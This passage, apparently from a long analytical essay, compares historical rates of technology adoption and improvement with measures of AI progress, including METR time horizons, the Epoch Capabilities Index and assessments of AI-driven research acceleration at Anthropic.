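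That comparison overstates AI's spread, because a firm counts as a user if one department writes advertisements with it, while the figure for motors measures their share of factory power. Working hours are a closer match. A later update to the 2024 survey, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put generative AI's share of American working hours at 5.7 percent in August 2025. Motors reached about 5 percent of factory power some fifteen years after factories first used them, and generative AI reached a similar share of working hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release. By either measure, AI has spread roughly four or five times as fast as the electric motor did. Epoch AI is right about speed so far, but motors had most of their effect on productivity after they passed half of factory power, and AI's share of working hours is still far below half.

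Effects on profit are harder to find. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that see any effect on operating profit was 37 percent, compared with 39 percent in McKinsey's 2025 survey. One explanation is that profits will come later, as they did with electric motors. Another is that competitors that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar effect in law, where both sides of a dispute can use AI to produce more documents and neither gains an advantage. McKinsey's profit figures are therefore compatible with either large productivity gains or none.

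Software gives a clearer view because each stage leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that testing, review and decisions about what to build take as long as before. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30 percent. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56 percent. Users also don't get more time to try new software when there are more releases, which may be why downloads did not rise with them.

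Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but calls the evidence for the economy as a whole early and mixed. So far, AI fits David's account of electricity quite well, though at several times the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow is weaker than their claim that adoption is only one step. They accept that their whole theory is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

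### Social changes that were fast

Society sometimes changes quickly, although both camps assume it changes slowly. Women in Iran had about 5.5 children on average in 1988 and about 2 by 2000, while a similar fall in Britain took from the 1870s to the 1930s. Iran's fall in births changed family life faster than electric motors changed American factories. Iran had a government family planning programme and fast-growing schooling for girls, but millions of couples decided for themselves to have fewer children.

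Opinion can also reverse within a generation. Gallup found that support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent of Americans in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015 and 71 percent in 2023, then slipped a little. In 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex couples to marry, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. No new technology forced these changes in opinion and law, which is consistent with Ogburn's view that non-material culture sometimes changes on its own.

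These cases may be exceptional, and people remember dramatic reversals better than stable opinions. In the United States, support for the death penalty and belief in God have changed far less over the same decades. Still, the cases show that norms don't always need many generations to change.

The geographer Danny Dorling argues in *Slowdown* (2020) that many social trends have been slowing since about 1970. He plots each quantity against its own rate of change, so when a quantity is still rising but by less each year, the curve bends back towards zero growth. His main example is world population, and he treats global temperature as an exception.

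Couples in Iran changed their behaviour very quickly, and population growth slowed as a result. This was rapid social change, but it also counts as part of Dorling's slowdown, because he doesn't measure how fast people change their behaviour. His evidence is strong for population, but we can learn little from it about how fast people can change a law or a habit when they want to.

### Which steps are fast and which are slow

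Waiting times make it possible to compare these cases, although each one starts and ends at a different kind of event.

| Change | Time |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT reaches 100 million users | 2 months |
| EU postpones its high-risk AI duties | 8 months |
| US firms using AI reach 22 percent, counted from ChatGPT | under 4 years |
| EU high-risk duties go from proposal to effect | 6 years and 7 months |
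| Iranian fertility falls from 5.5 to 2 | 12 years |
| US support for same-sex marriage rises from 27 to 71 percent | 27 years |
| US states follow Germany on accident compensation | about 30 years |
| Electric motors reach 78 percent of factory drive | 45 years |

The fastest steps are those a person can take alone and at little cost, such as opening a chatbot. Steps that need other people's agreement or expensive new equipment usually take years or decades. Speed also depends on how badly people want the change, which is why one legislature took more than six years to bring in a set of duties but eight months to delay them.

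This also explains why both camps can be right about AI. The harms often require only the fast step. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions, and the delusions some users developed while talking to chatbots, surprised most observers. Neither required a firm to reorganise or a parliament to vote. Most of the economic gains, however, depend on the slow steps. Ogburn's theory is therefore more useful for understanding how AI affects people in its first years, and David's for estimating when it will make them richer.

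## What long records of technologies show

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about how technologies improve, which is a separate question from how quickly people adopt them. Engineers and economists have compiled price and performance records for dozens of technologies, which makes it possible to check whether technologies improve at the same rate and whether that rate stays constant or rises.

### Forecasting years that have already happened

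A close fit to a whole record proves little, because a curve with enough adjustable numbers will fit almost anything. Suppose a product's true price falls 10 percent every year, and its recorded prices over five years are 100, 92, 80, 74 and 65, all within about 2 percent of the true ones. An exponential curve passes near these points, and a polynomial with five adjustable numbers passes exactly through them. Extending the curves two more years gives prices of 59 and 53 for the exponential, which are correct, but 25 and minus 93 for the polynomial.

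Researchers test rival curves by fitting each one to the early part of a record, forecasting the rest and comparing the errors. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, covers a case in which forecasters fitted curves to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and checked them against counts up to 2018. The review finds no generally accepted best method. These tests can only check forecasts against existing data, so a curve that is accurate over four years may still fail over several decades.

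### Improvement with time or with production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the test on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and compared six formulas. Two of these matter most here:

Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

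Here t is time, x is the number of units ever made, and B, m and w are constants for each technology. Under this general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that workers and engineers get better at making something as they make more of it.

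For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas to the data up to some past year and then forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They also tried a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that uses both time and total production. Like the polynomial above, it fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they dropped it from the comparison. Time and production rise together, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the improvement comes from each.

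Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries, usually at a slower rate than in computing. Bill Gates had called such improvement rare and said that computers had spoiled people's expectations.

Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production grows as x = A·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

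cost = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose costs fall by 10 percent a year and total production doubles every three years. Three years of falling costs make the product 27 percent cheaper, so "10 percent a year" and "27 percent per doubling" describe the same record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and when one law forecast too high or too low, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

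The two laws would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly. If total production doubled only every six years, costs would fall by about 5 percent a year under Wright's law but still by 10 percent under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws. Solar power may eventually provide one, since *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts its spread with S-curves, on which growth in production must slow.

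Moore's law implies that technologies improve with time whatever people do, whereas Wright's law makes improvement depend on people continuing to make and buy more. The Second World War offers a partial test, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons and not because prices had fallen. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in those years and attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated production and to the passage of time. This is some evidence that improvement is not purely inevitable, though a wartime economy is unusual.

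Over a few decades, a constant percentage rate describes the progress of many technologies well. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models 53 technologies this way, with a different average rate for each and random shocks. But Nagy and colleagues' records last only 10 to 39 years, which is too short to rule out a slowly rising rate. A doubling time that starts at five years and shrinks by 1 percent a year would be about four years after two decades and under two years after a century. Noisy prices could easily hide the change over the first two decades.

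The database also favours successful products. Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten unbroken years of data on both price and production, so a product that failed after three years was left out. Their results therefore describe how products improve while people keep making them.

### Seventeen hundred rates

Few technologies have long performance records, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates improvement rates from patents. It divides the US patent system into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. It then measures how central each domain's patents are in the citation network, which is roughly how many chains of citations between other patents run through them. Among 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents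 had improved faster, and the paper uses this relationship to predict a rate for every domain.

The predicted rates run from 1.9 to 228.8 percent a year, with an average of about 19 percent. The typical domain is slower, because a few very fast ones raise the average. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and 83 percent by less than 25 percent.

| Field | Improvement a year | Doubling time | Gain over 30 years |
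| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 42% | 2 years | 37,000 times |
| Average of all domains | 19% | 4 years | 190 times |
| Batteries | 13.3% | 5½ years | 42 times |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years | 13 times |
| Drilling | 6.5% | 11 years | 7 times |
| Slowest domain | 1.9% | 37 years | 1.8 times |

Chips improve only about three times as fast as batteries in percentage terms, but after thirty years they have gained nearly 900 times as much. Social change can keep up with the slower technologies for a while. Iran's birth rate, for example, fell at about the same percentage rate as electric motors improve.

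The method's slow and middling estimates are more trustworthy than its fast ones, because there is less data to check the fast ones against. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, an article on the study's 2021 version, gives a top rate of 216 percent a year, for systems that exchange information over several channels. At that rate, performance would rise about 100,000-fold in ten years. Most domains that improve faster than chips consist of software, and Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured software's long-run performance.

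An independent estimate for batteries is close to the patent estimate. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found that the price of lithium-ion cells per unit of energy stored fell by 13 percent a year between 1992 and 2016. The energy a cell holds per kilogram grew much more slowly, roughly tripling in 25 years, or about 4.5 percent a year. Even a single product can improve at different rates on different measures, and which measure matters depends on the user, since a car buyer cares about the price while an aircraft designer cares more about the weight.

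Singh and colleagues' method assigns each domain a constant rate of improvement, so it cannot show whether rates rise or fall. Rates have fallen for crops and aircraft. American farmers harvested about 55 bushels of maize an acre in 1960, 119 in 1990 and 171 in 2020. Yields rose by roughly the same amount in each thirty-year period, so growth slowed from 2.6 percent a year in the first to 1.2 percent in the second.

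The official airspeed record rose from 204 kilometres an hour in 1913 to 3,530 in 1976, doubling about every 15 years, but has not risen since. At that pace it would now be about 34,000 kilometres an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Airlines kept cutting the cost of flights after they stopped trying to make them faster, so whether aviation appears to have stalled depends on whether one measures speed or cost.

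### Computing before and after the transistor

Computing is the best documented case of a rising percentage rate of improvement. Jim Gray described three periods in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He measured performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, then divided it by the system's price over three years.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
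| --- | --- | --- |
| 1890–1960, before transistors | 7 years | 10% |
| 1955–1985, separate transistors and early chips | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 1985–1999, chips with very many transistors | 1 year | 100% |

These figures fit Nagy and colleagues' warning that Moore's law may hold only over short periods. They based this warning on earlier work showing that information technology had improved faster than exponentially.

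How much computing improved between 1910 and 1950 is uncertain, and two well-informed estimates differ by a factor of about 200. Kurzweil's doubling time for those decades was three years, while Gray's was seven years for a period that includes them. Over forty years, Kurzweil's figure implies a 10,000-fold improvement and Gray's only about a 50-fold one. Gray's slower rate would mean that progress accelerated more sharply later.

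Nordhaus compiled a longer series, which goes back to calculation by hand, and found that progress sped up greatly around the Second World War. The first transistor dates from 1947, and commercial computers did not use transistors until the 1950s. If Nordhaus's date is right, the speed-up began with relays and vacuum tubes, and the transistor continued it.

Some of the speed-up in Gray's last period may come from software gains that his figures for earlier periods leave out. Elsewhere in the lecture, he credits the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent. With the hardware gains alone, performance would have taken almost 18 months to double.

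Gray expected the exponential to end at some point, and he reported disagreement over whether the acceleration would last. At least for hardware, it did not. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, slightly slower than in Gray's middle period. That rate gives a 64-fold improvement over fifteen years, whereas yearly doubling would have given about 33,000-fold. AI chips gained more by using less precise arithmetic, which the comparison leaves out. Even so, the price of computing hardware now looks more like a fast exponential than the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted in 2001.

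### Eight centuries of small arms

The longest claimed record concerns weapons that one foot soldier can carry and use. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected more than 120 of them, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily over the whole period. The energy of the projectile, for instance, rose and fell in a complicated way. They therefore combined four properties into one score:

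score = k·V^2.0·D^2.35·M^0.61·R^0.39

V is the speed of the projectile, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the rate of fire. The constant k only sets the scale. Applied to some of the weapons in their data, the formula gives these results:

| Weapon | Year | Speed (m/s) | Range (m) | Mass (g) | Shots a minute | Score (longbow = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longbow | 1180 | 47 | 75 | 102 | 5 | 1 |
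| Handgonne (early hand cannon) | 1350 | 149 | 25 | 38 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 240 | 50 | 28 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 457 | 75 | 32 | 3 | 38 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 437 | 270 | 20 | 7 | 730 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 900 | 550 | 4 | 700 | 38,000 |

An early gun scores about a sixth as high as a longbow made 170 years earlier. Armies adopted guns anyway, partly because a recruit could learn to use one in weeks, while a good archer needed years of practice. The score leaves out training, cost and reliability.

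Kott and colleagues searched for the exponents and the growth curve together, so that the combined score would follow the curve as closely as possible. Some of the score's smoothness therefore comes from this fitting. They call the result a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance.

They tried five growth curves, including a plain exponential and Kurzweil's double exponential. In the "quadratic" and "cubic" curves, the logarithm of the score rises with the square or the cube of time. The fifth curve joins two plain exponentials at 1832, around when several important rifle parts were invented. They also fitted the curves to scores for weapons from before 1800 or before 1900 only, then compared the forecasts with later weapons.

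| Growth curve | Variation explained | BIC (lower is better) | Average forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 94.2% | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic | 95.5% | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic | 95.0% | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | 95.5% | −318 | 11.4% |
| Two exponentials | 96.1% | −334 | 15.3% |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The two joined exponentials fit the whole record best, but the quadratic curve forecast best, just ahead of the double exponential. Kott and colleagues chose the quadratic curve, partly for its simplicity. Forecasts deserve more weight than fit, and the joined exponentials rely on a break in 1832 that nobody in 1800 could have known about. But the five curves aren't fitted to quite the same data, because each has its own exponents, which change the score of every weapon. The small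 gaps between the curves are therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

Kott and colleagues decided against the plain exponential mainly because of a judgement about weapons. It fits best when the rate of fire has an exponent of only 0.02, which would mean that firing 700 shots a minute is barely better than firing three. They found this implausible, given how hard armies had worked to make guns fire faster. That is a good reason to distrust the exponential version of the score, but it relies on hindsight.

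On the quadratic curve, the score's doubling time fell from 182 years in 1300 to 46 years in 1600 and 23 years in 2000. The shortening is meaningful, but the lengths themselves are not, because they depend on the exponents chosen for the formula. Kott and colleagues set the exponent for speed at 2 so that the formula would resemble the one for kinetic energy. If they had set it at 1 and scaled the other exponents to match, every doubling time would have been twice as long and the curve would have fit equally well. The results therefore can't be used to compare how fast guns and batteries improved.

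Range affects the score most. The score rises about 1,000-fold from the Brown Bess to the M27, and longer range alone contributes a factor of 108. But effective range, the distance at which a soldier has an acceptable chance of hitting and disabling an enemy, is hard to establish for a medieval archer. Doubling the estimate for the longbow would multiply its score by five.

Kott and colleagues included every weapon in their collection that met their criteria, rather than picking ones that fit the curve, but they chose to study a line of technology already known to have succeeded. This makes steady progress look more dependable than it was for people at the time. The bow, the musket and the assault rifle form a line of improving weapons in hindsight, but someone in 1300 trying to follow the future of infantry weapons might have chosen the sword or the pike, both of which armies later gave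 up. The data also come mainly from western Europe and the United States, where guns kept improving. A similar study of Japan, where gun design changed little between the early seventeenth and the mid-nineteenth century, would include two centuries with almost no growth.

The newest weapons also fall below the quadratic curve. The highest score in the data equals the curve's value for 1991 and is less than half its value for 2018. One explanation is that armies have lost interest in improving rifles on these four measures, since missiles and drones now do much of the killing at long range.

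### Why technology has no single rate

Most of the records show exponential trends lasting decades, at rates from about 2 percent a year to 40 percent or more. Few cover more than a century. Progress in computing sped up and then slowed again, and the small-arms trend depends on a score that its makers designed to be regular. The percentage rate of progress has therefore sometimes risen, but there is little sign that this is normal.

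The speed of technology as a whole depends on how the individual technologies combine, so an average of all these rates would not measure it. If one technology doubles every ten years, another doubles every two, and both start at 1, an index that adds them up grows by 24 percent in the first year. Ten years later, the faster technology makes up almost all of the total, and the index grows by 39 percent a year, even though neither technology's growth rate has changed.

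If a job needs both technologies, the one that improves more slowly becomes a bottleneck, as human work does when AI takes over only part of a job. If each technology accounts for half of the time at first, the whole job gets 22 percent faster in the first year, but after ten years it is gaining only 9 percent a year. Designers of electric airliners, for example, have computers thousands of times faster than those of thirty years ago, but they are still waiting for lighter batteries.

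## Whether AI progress is itself speeding up

Few technologies improve at a rising percentage rate for long. AI might, because AI systems can do some of the research that makes the next ones better. But AI companies have also spent more every year, so faster progress alone would not prove that AI is improving itself.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the best-known measure of how fast AI improves. To calculate it, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter tasks. The tasks took them between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

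An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·log₂(h/t)

Here p is the system's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50 percent.

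If a system has a 50 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves, it has a 67 percent chance on an 8-hour task (odds of 2 to 1) and an 80 percent chance on a 4-hour task (4 to 1). These numbers are close to METR's results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80 percent horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

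A system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Because it fails at the other half and METR tests only certain kinds of task, the horizon does not mean that the system can replace an engineer for two days.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
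| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

Most of these values come from a table METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20 percent cut is only about a third of a doubling, or about one month of progress at the fastest rate METR has estimated.

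### How fast the horizon doubles

In 2025 METR estimated that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In its January 2026 update, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are around four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8 and an 89-day one by 17.

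Some of the change in METR's estimates may come from revisions to its tests. For the January update, METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values generally stayed within the old margins of error, but small revisions can shift a trend that covers only two years.

The table suggests a rising percentage rate, which is acceleration in the stricter sense. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. The 3.4-month figure is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The ends of that interval give doubling times of 4.8 and 2.1 months, both shorter than the earlier six months.

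Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings were easier between 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 took place in that range, yet models improved faster after o1, when each doubling had become harder.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Companies started by using a small share of their computing power for this, so they could increase that share quickly. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as their total computing power. Kurzweil's model of growing investment has the same limit.

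### Why the scale fails above 16 hours

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. To find the point where a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks the system can't do.

Suppose a test includes ten tasks that take people ten hours each, and the odds of success again double each time task length halves. The horizon is then ten hours multiplied by the odds of success on those tasks.

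| Tasks solved out of ten | Odds of success | Estimated horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 10 hours |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 40 hours |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 90 hours |
| 10 | no failures | no upper limit |

One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and a perfect score removes the upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The apparent jump in early 2026 could therefore be partly due to chance.

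*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November 2026. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

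The continued exponential growth is some evidence against Ge and colleagues' two-part S-curve, whose projections fall below METR's trend from about July 2026. It is weaker evidence about work whose results nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin had already criticised the original tasks as unrealistic. A computer scores them all, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. He also objected that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

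These objections apply more to the length of the horizon than to its growth. If the people METR timed were all five times slower than experts, every horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would still be right. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For example, outsiders might lose more time on long tasks, where knowing a codebase helps most, and this would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it does.

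### A second measure without a natural zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many AI tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models reach the top of any single test. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

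Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score again rose about 15 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so a steady gain of 15 points a year doesn't necessarily mean that progress is linear. Epoch AI could have given GPT-5 a score of 50 instead of 150 without changing any comparison between models. The rise to GPT-6 Astra would then be 32 percent instead of 11 percent.

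The same line can also describe exponential growth. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which agrees with the later estimates from METR's data. Progress looks linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in hours, just as a steady rise in a chess player's rating multiplies the odds of winning.

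The slope after the change in 2024 is almost twice the earlier one. Moving the zero or changing the size of a point would not alter that ratio, so the change is more meaningful than the straight line. Only stretching one part of the scale more than another could remove the difference. The overall score also does not show differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scores 164, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

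### From 16 hours to a thousand years of work

A task of 2 million hours would take one person a thousand years at 2,000 hours a year. It is 125,000 times as long as a 16-hour task, a difference of about 17 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 4.1 years | spring 2030 |
| 4 months | 5.7 years | late 2031 |
| 7 months | 9.9 years | early 2036 |

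The starting point affects the date much less than the doubling time does. Starting from the 80 percent horizon of 4 hours adds only two doublings, which take six months at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest. Even if METR's horizons were ten times too long, the date would be only ten months to two years later.

Nobody could use such a task to check the forecast, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, and a thousand working years is about 25 careers. A thousand people could share the work for a year, but their total hours would depend on how well they coordinated as well as how hard the task was. METR would also need many such tasks, including some that the AI fails, and timing people on just one would cost $200 million at $100 an hour. Existing projects of that size, such as large operating systems, are a poor substitute because AI systems may have trained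 on the finished code.

Length also becomes a poor guide to difficulty. A thousand years of work might consist of a million separate two-hour repairs, most of which a system with a 16-hour horizon could do today, or of one investigation in which every step depends on the last. AI Productivity reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects the concept of a time horizon to start to break down at around 100 hours.

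Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to extrapolate even one year ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours. Within weeks she thought that was too low, and went on to predict more than 100 hours. She changed her forecast because of measurements like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's staff had warned against relying on.

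### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published the most figures on AI's part in its own research. Its figures below are all self-reported, and Tom's Hardware notes that the coding figures are also unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

| Anthropic's measure | Reported figure |
| --- | --- |
| Merged code written by Claude | over 80% in May 2026 |
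| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 rate |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months |
| Speed-up of training code in an internal test | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |

None of these measures how fast AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The 26 percent figure is more relevant to whether AI progress is speeding up, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

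Staff estimates are weaker still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even an earlier estimate of four times is very unlikely to be right, if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

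### An outside look at Anthropic

METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

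The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

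The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the scores well. A jump could come from building a larger model, so only the steeper growth afterwards would suggest feedback.

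METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But companies can also buy more of other inputs. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

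Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, partly on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That makes it less likely that the team saw what it hoped to see, but it does not replace the redacted evidence.

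### Twice as fast as what

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, though Benzinga (2026) reports that it had become less confident of this. In September it again found no sustained doubling.

Anthropic's August finding and METR's differ less than they seem to, because METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared it with what progress would be now without AI. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as in METR's central figures, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's August claim could therefore still be true in October.

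Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's report or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

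Faster progress at Anthropic does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI as a whole. The best public ECI score has kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its own scores rise faster without advancing the frontier. But Anthropic's fastest progress may be in models that the public index does not include. If so, the public scores should start to rise faster once Anthropic and its competitors release such models.

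### Shorter tasks in real work

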